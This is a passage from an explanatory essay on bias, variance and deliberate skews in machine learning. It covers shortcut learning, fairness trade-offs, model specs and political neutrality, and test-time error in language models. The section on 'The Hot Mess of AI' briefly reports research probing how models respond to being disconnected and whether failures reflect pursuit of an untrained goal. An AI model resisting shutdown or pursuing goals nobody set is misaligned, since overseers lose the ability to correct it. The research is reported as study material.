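Conditions can also differ between places. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images by hospital system alone would therefore place a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it 86 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

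One of the networks identified the hospital system from the image almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The network trained on both systems ranked such pairs of images correctly 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from those systems, but only 82 per cent of the time on X-rays from a third. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the outcome in the training conditions but has no stable connection with it.

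A designer could make the same mistake on purpose by building in a tendency to report pneumonia more often for images from Mount Sinai. This skew would match the facts, reduce the error and pass any test on held-back images from the two systems. It would be useless at a third hospital, and it would do harm at a new hospital that used similar markers but had few cases of pneumonia.

Systems can also score equally well in testing and then behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification and introduces it with a model of an epidemic. Suppose that early in an outbreak the number of infected people grows by about 10 per cent a day. This fits a disease in which each infected person infects 0.3 others a day for an average of five days. It fits equally well if each infects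 0.15 others a day for an average of 20 days, so early case numbers cannot distinguish the two diseases. If nothing else changes, the standard model predicts that the first will eventually infect about 58 per cent of the population and the second about 94 per cent.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. In another experiment, copies of a network for diagnosing eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

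Underspecification is a better reason to build in assumptions than general uncertainty is. If doctors know from other evidence that people stay infectious for about five days, a designer can build that into the epidemic model and rule out the wrong forecast. An assumption without such evidence would also let the designer choose between models that fit equally well, but the choice could easily be wrong, and an ordinary test would not reveal the mistake.

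### When nobody can quantify the uncertainty

Brighton argues that in many real environments it makes no sense to call any method optimal, because a method can be optimal only relative to a model that gives probabilities to everything that might happen. Researchers studying bank failures may have data from only one or two financial crises, and new regulations may cause banks to fail for new reasons. Researchers can make up the missing probabilities, but a method that is optimal under them may not work well in the world.

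Brighton thinks methods can still be compared by their errors. He cites a study of about 8,500 American banks, 442 of which failed. Each of five standard indicators of a bank's condition improved a model's fit to past failures. But when the researchers estimated the models from small samples and tested them on other banks, a single indicator of liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) predicted failures best. This supports using the simpler model on similar banks, but it does not show that liquidity is the true cause of failure or that no other model would do better.

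Brighton also objects to explaining the success of simple rules by a prior, as Parpart and colleagues do, because nobody knows the correct prior in these cases. The objection doesn't undermine their finding that intermediate models beat the simple rules, since that finding came from comparing errors. But if the environment can change unpredictably, the method with the lowest error last year may not have the lowest next year.

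The claim that evolution has fitted human biases to uncertain environments runs into the same difficulty. Fabi and Hagendorff report the view that biases become harmful when the current environment no longer matches the one to which people adapted. Such a mismatch is most likely in a rapidly changing environment, which is also where Fabi and Hagendorff most want to use human biases. One possible answer is that people have adapted to change itself. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite research suggesting that how much people rely on recent events depends on their environment. A machine would then need to copy how people adjust this reliance, which a skew of fixed strength would not do.

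### Testing on later periods and other sites

A designer can at least make the test resemble the change the system will face. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish out-of-sample tests, which use a random part of the same data, from out-of-population tests, which use data from a later period or another place. A lender can train the system with and without the skew on loans made up to 2018, test both versions on loans from 2019, then add the 2019 loans to the training data and test on 2020, and so on. A hospital network can leave each hospital out of training in turn and test on it. If the skew helps in the random test but not in the later years or the other hospitals, its benefit probably depends on conditions that change over time or between hospitals.

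The M5 winner used a test of this kind, checking each model on the last four 28-day periods of the available data and considering both the average of its errors and how much they varied. Of the 672 teams that produced at least one set of forecasts better than the best benchmark, only 415 finally selected a set that beat it.

Once the system is in use, the designer has to check whether the assumption still holds. If the lender's built-in default rate is 3 per cent and a recession raises the true rate to 8 per cent, about eight of the next 100 loans to reach their end will fail. If the true rate were still 3 per cent, the chance of eight or more failures would be only about 1 per cent, so even 100 loans can give a useful warning. But loans take time to fail. In the meantime the lender can compare new applicants with earlier ones, which may reveal covariate shift, but not a change in how likely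 similar applicants are to default.

Retraining several copies of the system is another early check. If the copies agree on old cases but disagree on new ones, the training data probably do not determine how to treat the new cases. Agreement is less informative, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

The lender must also be able to correct the system quickly. Letting the data override the skew is enough in a stable environment, but after a change the old data also slow the correction. Suppose the lender drops the built-in rate and uses 20,000 old loans, of which 3 per cent failed, together with 1,000 new ones, of which 8 per cent failed. The combined estimate is 3.2 per cent. If each old loan counts only a hundredth as much as a new one, the estimate is 7.2 per cent. In stable years, however, this weighting would make the estimate less precise, with a standard error of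 about 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.12. The lender can choose the weight that would have given the best forecasts in past years, preferably including a recession.

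## Skews chosen for ethical or political reasons

A lender who tests a skew on later years already knows that the system should predict whether borrowers repay. Fabi and Hagendorff's second proposal changes what a system should predict. They want developers to select training data from people with ethically desirable traits, even where most people behave differently.

### Training on chosen people

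Developers of medical AI often let only experts label their images. Fabi and Hagendorff would be similarly selective about data from everyday behaviour. A self-driving car would learn from considerate drivers, a chatbot from edited and reviewed texts, and a social network's recommender from users who reflect before they react. While other researchers try to make systems fairer by removing skews from the training data, Fabi and Hagendorff would add skews towards values such as health, safety and sustainability.

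In one of Fabi and Hagendorff's cases, an online shop's recommender normally learns from all customers and is meant to increase sales. The shop could instead use searches, reviews and product views to identify customers who care about health or the environment, and train its recommendations, search rankings and prices on their data alone. Fabi and Hagendorff expect this to encourage healthier and more sustainable shopping.

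Suppose 30 per cent of all customers who buy detergent choose a refillable bottle, compared with 80 per cent of the eco-conscious ones. A system that learns from everyone will estimate the share at about 30 per cent, and one that learns only from eco-conscious customers will estimate it at about 80 per cent. The second estimate is unbiased if the aim is to predict what an eco-conscious customer would buy, but if the aim is to predict what the next customer will buy, it has a statistical bias of 50 percentage points, which more data will not reduce. Because the bias depends on the aim, the shop cannot use the bias-variance trade-off to decide which estimate to prefer.

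The selection doesn't reduce variance either. If 100 of the shop's 1,000 detergent buyers are eco-conscious, the variance of their estimated share is 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0016. For all 1,000 it is 0.3 × 0.7/1,000 = 0.00021, so discarding the other customers makes the variance nearly eight times as large. The trade-off matters again once the shop has chosen its new aim. With data on only a handful of eco-conscious customers, for example, it might get a better estimate of their share by pulling it slightly towards everyone else's.

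The proposal therefore needs an ethical justification. The shop would have to defend the goal, its right to steer customers who haven't asked to be steered, and its choice of whom to learn from. Hardly anyone objects to teaching cars to drive safely, but many would object to a shop that secretly promoted its own idea of a good life.

Choosing whose data to include raises a further problem. Fabi and Hagendorff list signs that a driver is dangerous. Some are direct, such as following other cars too closely, while others are only correlated with accidents, such as being young, male or poor, or having poor mental health. Filtering by the direct signs removes dangerous driving from the data, but filtering by income also removes careful drivers who are poor, and perhaps with them the roads and older cars they drive. Fabi and Hagendorff note that people largely inherit their social position and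 that injustice affects it. A chatbot that learned only from edited prose would have the same weakness, since few of its examples would resemble the way many of its users write.

### Why no system is fair in every sense

Fabi and Hagendorff reply that no neutral alternative exists. They cite a 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that no system can be perfectly fair, and add that neutrality can itself be a political position.

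The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Sterkenburg summarises the dispute over its fairness in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025. Critics charged that the program's rates of false alarms and misses differed between groups. Other researchers later showed that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their group. Both findings can be true at once, as the following invented figures show.

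| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 32 |
| Labelled high risk | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| False alarms among those who do not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Misses among those who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

In both groups, 80 per cent of the people labelled high risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those labelled low risk do, so the labels mean the same thing in each group. But a member of group A who would not reoffend is more than three times as likely to be labelled high risk as a member of group B who would not. If the program instead had false-alarm and miss rates of 20 per cent in both groups, only about 65 per cent of the people it labelled high risk in group B would reoffend, and the label would mean different things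 in the two groups. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes.

A court therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and no developer can keep a promise to build a system that is fair in every sense. But the proof, like the no-free-lunch theorems, does not support any particular skew, and choosing between two fairness criteria does not require training on a morally selected group of people.

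### Do learning systems depend on values from the start?

Some philosophers think ethical or political values enter a learning system before anyone chooses a fairness criterion. They distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy, which are supposed to lead to the truth, from non-epistemic ones, such as ending hunger or promoting a religion.

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that non-epistemic values are essential to choosing between theories. The argument has roughly four steps:

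1. Without any assumption about the problem, all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy on new cases.
2. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis.
3. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, don't help, because they count in favour of a hypothesis only if they make it more likely to be accurate.
4. Something else has to settle the choice, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

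Earlier philosophers had relied on examples from politically sensitive fields. In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan points out that an opponent could attribute such examples only to the failings of individual scientists or the special character of those fields. A theorem about all learning would avoid both objections.

One critic attacks the first step with an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and someone who knows nothing else wants the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. If lengths of 0–1 cm and 1–2 cm are equally likely, the answer is one half. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and if the four 1 cm² ranges of area are equally likely, the answer is one quarter. Their volumes go up to 8 cm³, and if the eight 1 cm³ ranges of volume are equally likely, it is one eighth. These answers cannot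 all be right, and choosing one means deciding that length, area or volume is the right description, which is already an assumption about the problem. The equal averages therefore do not describe a person who assumes nothing.

Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, also deny that the theorems give all hypotheses the same expected error. They point to the Robot Scientist, a 2004 system that could propose hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, and interpret the results. They argue that only epistemic values played a part in how it built and tested hypotheses. This is a good reason to doubt that every inference involves a political judgement. The argument is less convincing about how much evidence the system should require before accepting a hypothesis, because the right amount may depend on the harm a mistake would do.

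These replies don't entirely refute Dotan's argument. Sterkenburg notes that Dotan needs only the weaker claim that data never determine a choice without further assumptions, which other versions of the theorems support without a uniform average. Sterkenburg instead objects that the last step is "overly quick". A designer can base the further assumptions on beliefs about the task. For example, in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built one of the first convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. They assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would be useful in other parts too. Their reason was epistemic, since they believed this was true of images and expected the assumption to make the network more accurate.

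Such beliefs may have no ultimate justification, but Sterkenburg points out that ethical values could not provide one either. If they could, they would solve the problem of induction.

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, reaches a conclusion similar to Dotan's with a different argument. Evidence always fits more than one conclusion, so scientists and engineers need standards for choosing between them. The usual list, from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, includes accuracy, consistency, breadth, fruitfulness and simplicity. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that these epistemic standards can't be separated from social ones. For example, Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, while some feminist philosophers prefer novel theories because accepted ones have often ignored women. Johnson argues that a researcher's reasons for preferring any standard will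 be partly political.

Johnson also argues that a standard can absorb the values of the society that uses it. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. The researchers who tested the drug had treated men's metabolism as the normal case, which was simpler than studying both sexes separately.

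The case clearly shows that a simplifying assumption can seem neutral and still harm one group. It is weaker evidence that epistemic and social values are inseparable, because the assumption was also false, and testing the drug's effects by sex could have revealed this. But someone first had to think the difference was worth testing, and social values plausibly influenced that judgment.

Sterkenburg takes a middle position, which seems the most persuasive. Values influence machine learning almost trivially, since people start projects for practical reasons and the results affect other people. The more interesting question is why engineers make each choice. Some of their reasons are epistemic, as with LeCun's assumption about images, but many choices have no single best answer on epistemic grounds. LeCun's team judged that digits from post passing through Buffalo, New York, were representative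 enough. They also trained the network on squared error instead of the number of misread digits, because their training method needs a smooth measure of error. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with ethical and social values, but concludes that engineers can't avoid value judgements when they turn a theory into a working system.

Sterkenburg also suggests treating a fairness criterion, or a measure of how bad each error is, as part of the goal. The designer first decides what counts as success and then looks for assumptions that help the system achieve it. Sterkenburg concedes that these two stages are hard to separate in real systems, but the distinction is still useful for judging a skew, because evidence can show that an assumption is wrong, whereas a goal needs an ethical defence.

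### Putting the value into the decision

Johnson's other main argument concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts a conclusion. The certainty required depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Sterkenburg's report of one example, a program that detects people needs less accuracy to switch on an office light than to stop a car from hitting them.

The cost of mistakes does not have to affect the program's estimates, however. Suppose a hospital uses a system that estimates the probability p that a patient has a dangerous infection. A missed infection costs 9 units and an unnecessary treatment costs 1. Treating the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p, and waiting has an expected cost of 9p. Treatment is therefore better if

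9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1.

The hospital can treat every patient whose estimated probability of infection is above 0.1. This gives a missed infection nine times the weight of a false alarm without skewing the estimates.

Alternatively, a designer could leave the threshold at one half and multiply the odds of infection by nine in every estimate. A probability of 0.1 would then appear as 0.5, and the hospital would treat the same patients. But the inflated figures would mislead anyone using them for a different purpose. Suppose a second clinic's treatment has worse side effects, so that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm and the right threshold is 0.2. A patient with a true probability of 0.12 appears as 0.55, so the clinic treats the patient. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.88 from treating and only 0.48 from waiting. Uninflated estimates also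 let doctors compare the predictions with what happens to patients, and change the threshold without retraining the system.

Philosophers usually credit Richard Jeffrey with a general version of this reply to the argument from inductive risk, in which scientists report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Sterkenburg points out that getting probabilities from a model itself requires further practical choices. For example, a very simple model will estimate some patients' probabilities badly whatever the designer does. It may then make sense to count misses more heavily during training, so that the model makes its mistakes where they do the least harm.

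Shrinkage can move an estimate across the hospital's threshold, as it did across the delivery company's. If 5 per cent of patients have the infection, pulling one patient's estimate of 0.14 halfway towards that average gives 0.095, so the hospital would no longer treat the patient.

### Who bears the remaining error

An average error can also hide who gets the worse predictions. Suppose a health service estimates the need for a treatment in ten communities. Each estimate is right on average and has an expected squared error of 4. The service then pulls every estimate halfway towards a common target fixed in advance. As with the delivery company, this reduces the variance from 4 to 1 and adds a squared bias equal to a quarter of the squared distance between the truth and the target.

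The true need in nine of the communities is 1 unit from the target, so their error falls to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. In the tenth it is 6 units away, so the error there rises to 1 + 9 = 10. The average error is

(9 × 1.25 + 10)/10 = 2.125.

The average error has fallen by almost half, but the error for the tenth community has risen to two and a half times its previous level. If the service weights the communities by population and the tenth contains only 2 per cent of the people, the average is even lower, at about 1.4.

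The error in the tenth community has also become more systematic. Its estimate was typically about 2 units too high or too low before the change, and is now on average 3 units too close to the target. If the community needs more treatment than the others, the service will probably send it too little year after year, whereas random errors would have partly cancelled out. Ambien's single dose was an extreme case of this, because it completely ignored the difference between two groups.

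Methods like Efron and Morris's put small minorities at particular risk because they pull estimates hardest toward the overall average where data are scarce. This helps a small group that resembles the others, but a small group that differs from them has too little data to show the difference. The thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson found among minority borrowers could leave those borrowers with this problem.

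The service can protect the tenth community with a limit like the one Efron and Morris used for Roberto Clemente. Suppose the service moves each estimate halfway to the target, but never by more than 1 unit. The results below assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Expected squared error | Each of the nine communities | Tenth community | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 4 | 4 | 4 |
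| Halfway to the target | 1.25 | 10 | 2.125 |
| Halfway, but by at most 1 unit | 2.1 | 4.9 | 2.35 |

The limit keeps almost nine tenths of the improvement in the average and removes most of the harm to the tenth community. The service can apply it without knowing in advance which community is unusual. But if the service cared only about the community with the largest error, it would still choose the first row. The choice between the rows is ethical, and the service can make it properly only if it looks at each community's error as well as the average. If it can collect more data from the tenth community, it may be able to avoid the choice.

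### Stating the chosen tendencies openly

Few of these techniques apply to a chatbot's answer to a political question. There is often no single true outcome to predict and no threshold to set according to a value judgement, so the slant is in the wording of the answer. Developers and governments have responded by publishing rules for how chatbots should behave.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

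According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The value of human agency here means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. An online shop that secretly steered its customers towards greener products would fit badly with that value, even if it served a good cause.

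A published target lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the previous one, which he considers solid, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted AI that more people could understand and help to shape; publishing the spec clearly helps with understanding, but OpenAI still writes the rules.

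The US government has set rules for the language models it buys. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

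The exception matters for deliberate skews because it seems to allow some ideological tendencies if the developer discloses them clearly enough. Agencies must ask vendors for their usage policies, summaries of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask about system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), content filters and the results of political bias tests. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding a model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applies the rules to that department's own purchases.

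These conditions apply only to government contracts. Even critics of the executive order may agree that officials should not rely on a system with a hidden partisan slant. It is harder to decide what counts as ideological. A developer who trains a model to favour sustainable products might defend this on public health grounds, and an official might still call it ideology. The memo gives no formula for settling such a dispute.

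In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no formula could completely settle what counts as neutral. They argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger, and that neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. They still think neutrality is worth approximating, because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and because it is often hard to know which view is right. But they would not pursue it regardless of the consequences. For example, if one side of a debate relies on poorer evidence, treating both sides equally may make a model less reliable, which would put the two federal principles in conflict.

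Fisher and colleagues judge eight ways of approximating neutrality on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Each falls short on at least one of these.

| Approach | What happens | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
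| Output transparency | It labels the slant of each answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives different kinds of user much the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different slants | Safety, clarity |

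The ratings are judgements, and some depend heavily on the case. Refusing to say how much a government should spend on schools does a user little harm, but refusing to explain a minority's legal rights could do real harm. Fisher and colleagues also tested existing models. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the test covered nine models and 7,314 political queries. Refusals scored perfectly on safety but poorly on usefulness, while answers that presented several views scored well on fairness but risked overwhelming the reader.

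Fisher and colleagues add that language models produce answers partly at random, so a model could be neutral on average and still give slanted answers. A model that praised one party in half its answers and the other party in the rest would have an average lean of zero, but every user who asked a single question would get a partisan answer.

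## Measuring systematic and random error in a finished language model

Asking a chatbot the same question many times can show whether it usually favours one political party, which a single answer cannot. If an answer scores +1 when it favours one party and −1 when it favours the other, and the target is 0, then a model that favours each party in half of its answers has a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 1, while a model that always favours the first party has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but only the first model's errors cancel out over many answers.

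### One model, many answers

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a finished model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can split its error into test-time bias and test-time variance with the usual decomposition, averaging over these repeated answers instead of over training samples.

Test-time bias and variance can differ a great deal from the bias and variance that retraining would show. The delivery company's plain average had no statistical bias and a variance of 4 across all the sets of four test days the company might have had. But once the company has its four days, recalculating the average always gives the same figure, so its test-time variance is zero and its whole error counts as test-time bias. Similarly, a language model that picked up a wrong date from an accident of its training data may repeat that date every time.

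Repeatedly sampling a finished model's answers does not measure the variance that the argument for deliberately biased systems relies on, which is the variance between models trained on different samples. A deliberate bias could reduce that variance without making the finished model's answers more consistent. Conversely, a developer can remove nearly all the variation in a model's answers to the same question by making it always choose the most likely next word, but the model will then repeat its mistakes.

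### The share of error that is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used test-time bias and variance to study how AI systems fail. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

total variance / (total squared bias + total variance).

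On two-way questions, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If a model gets a question wrong a fraction q of the time, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), which add up to q. The table compares two models that are both wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 20% of the time on every question | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
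| Always wrong on the same 20% of questions | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the bias-variance decomposition based on the logarithms of probabilities, but found similar patterns with squared error. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, these were three answers to each of ten prompts with different worked examples. For software, they recorded which tests each repair passed.

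Hägele and colleagues did this research in summer 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models. The main results were as follows:

- **Reasoning length.** The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This also held when they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.
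- **Size and difficulty.** On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share than small ones. On the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both.
- **Combining answers.** For o4-mini, averaging E answers to a science question divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged.

Letting models reason longer also reduced the share slightly in most cases. Averaging is often impossible when a model acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

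### Objections to the measure

Critics object that variance's share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has a share of 99.9 per cent, although it is almost never wrong. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has a share of zero. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepts the second example but replies that the measure is meant to describe what failures look like when they occur, and that companies are already working hard to make them rarer. He adds that a model's bad behaviour is less dangerous if it isn't consistent from one occasion to the next. This is a reasonable defence of the research question, but anyone choosing between two systems still needs to know the bias and the variance themselves.

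The share can also rise simply because a model improves. The first model in the table is right 80 per cent of the time and has a share of 80 per cent. If it answered every question correctly 95 per cent of the time, its share would rise to 95 per cent, even though two of its answers to the same question would disagree far less often. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect is stronger in the logarithmic version, where the share is 100 per cent if eight of nine answers are correct but 12.5 per cent if eight of nine are the same wrong answer.

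Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for three model families, using the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. They tried four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This is strong evidence against interpreting the original result to mean that larger models are less consistent. Critics had already complained that the original paper emphasised the few experiments in which the share rose with size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more systematic.

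The link with reasoning length is harder to explain by accuracy. Models reason longest on the questions they most often get wrong, and the arithmetic above implies that a higher error rate should, if anything, lower the share.

Difficulty could still explain the link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors, since models may both reason longer and vary more on hard questions. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question was meant to rule this out. One critic answers that some questions have a single answer that looks plausible at first and several others that only a long argument could support, so longer attempts would vary more because of the question, whatever the model. Sohl-Dickstein calls the link with length extremely robust. The link is enough to forecast that errors on long tasks will be less consistent, but showing that long reasoning causes the inconsistency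 would require an experiment that rules out the critic's explanation.

### Newer models and slanted models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 chat models, some as recent as Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions. Each question had one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into groups that contradicted each other. On average, the models took the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. This doesn't show that they are consistent on harder tasks. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) compared three runs each of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on software problems. Gemini varied the least between runs in whether it solved the same problem.

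A result from Graham and colleagues suggests that training a deliberate skew into a model can add variance instead of removing it. They tested versions of GPT-4.1 trained on economics answers with a left- or right-wing slant. These versions contradicted themselves more than ordinary GPT-4.1, although the test questions were mostly about other subjects and the models' scores on school mathematics had not fallen. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored their consistency, but a developer who used this remedy would have to check that the intended slant survived. The researchers ran only a few trials of this kind.

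### When a majority vote helps

The type of error determines whether repeated answers can correct it. Suppose a model gets each two-way question wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt. A majority of five answers is wrong only if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20 to about 5.8 per cent. A model that is always wrong on the same 20 per cent of questions, for example because of a built-in skew, stays at 20 per cent however many answers it gives.

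The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time on three quarters of the questions and 65 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average error rate is still 20 per cent, but a majority vote of five answers is wrong 19.2 per cent of the time. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches 25 per cent, because the wrong answer wins on nearly all of the hard questions. Even if the votes on a given question are independent, one wrong answer makes another more likely, because it suggests that the question is one of the hard ones.

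Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. With enough votes, a model is right only on the questions where its most common answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of a set of hard science questions. Strong models have less to gain from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that if a model solves 98 per cent of a set of problems at the first attempt, further attempts are redundant for most of them.

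With more than two options, the result also depends on how the wrong answers are spread, as *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows. Suppose a model chooses the right option 40 per cent of the time. The right option eventually wins the vote if the other 60 per cent of answers are split equally between two wrong options, but eventually loses if they all go to one wrong option.

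Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both modes. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on the science questions, the probability of a match rose from 65 to 77 per cent. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37 to 14 per cent on average, and the two effects on voting roughly cancelled out.

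This does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who compared shorter with longer reasoning and also counted switches between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Its wrong answers are all identical, but half of its squared error still comes from variance.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems and found concentrated errors even in models that almost never fail. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Voting removed the random failures but not the concentrated ones.

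Answers from other models can correct mistakes that one model keeps repeating. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, consulted three different models whenever a model's intermediate answer differed from its final one. This improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests, including one where it rose from 59 to 66 per cent. The method works less well if the other models have the same skew, for example because their developers chose the same training data.

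### Errors that add up

Many tasks add a system's errors together. Suppose the delivery company tests N routes for four days each, every route really saves 2 minutes, and the company wants to know the total saving. For each route, as before, halving gives a bias of −1 and a variance of 1, while the plain average has a bias of 0 and a variance of 4. If the errors on different routes are independent, the variances add up to N with halving and 4N without it. The biases from halving add up to −N, so the squared bias of the total is N². The expected squared error of the total is therefore N² + N with halving and 4N without it.

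| Routes in the total | Halved averages | Plain averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 110 | 40 |

Halving improves the estimate for each route but makes the total for ten routes almost three times as bad. The same can happen when a language model estimates every item in a budget, or makes a long series of small decisions whose effects accumulate. In both cases, the skewed model would score better on a test of single answers.

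The independence assumption fails if the company tests all the routes on the same four days, because unusual traffic then affects all of them. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total over N routes is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With ten routes and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5. The squared error becomes 220 for the plain averages and 100 + 55 = 155 for the halved ones, so halving is better again. The two methods tie at a correlation of about 0.26.

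Bay and Yearick use the same factor to calculate how many independent answers a set of n correlated ones is worth when estimating a model's accuracy:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors in a language model's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, averaging a thousand answers reduces random error less than averaging ten independent ones would. Errors will be correlated if, for example, the model misreads a document at the start of a task and bases every later estimate on that misreading. Later steps that depend on earlier ones may also amplify or correct earlier errors instead of simply adding new ones, so the developer has to test the whole task.

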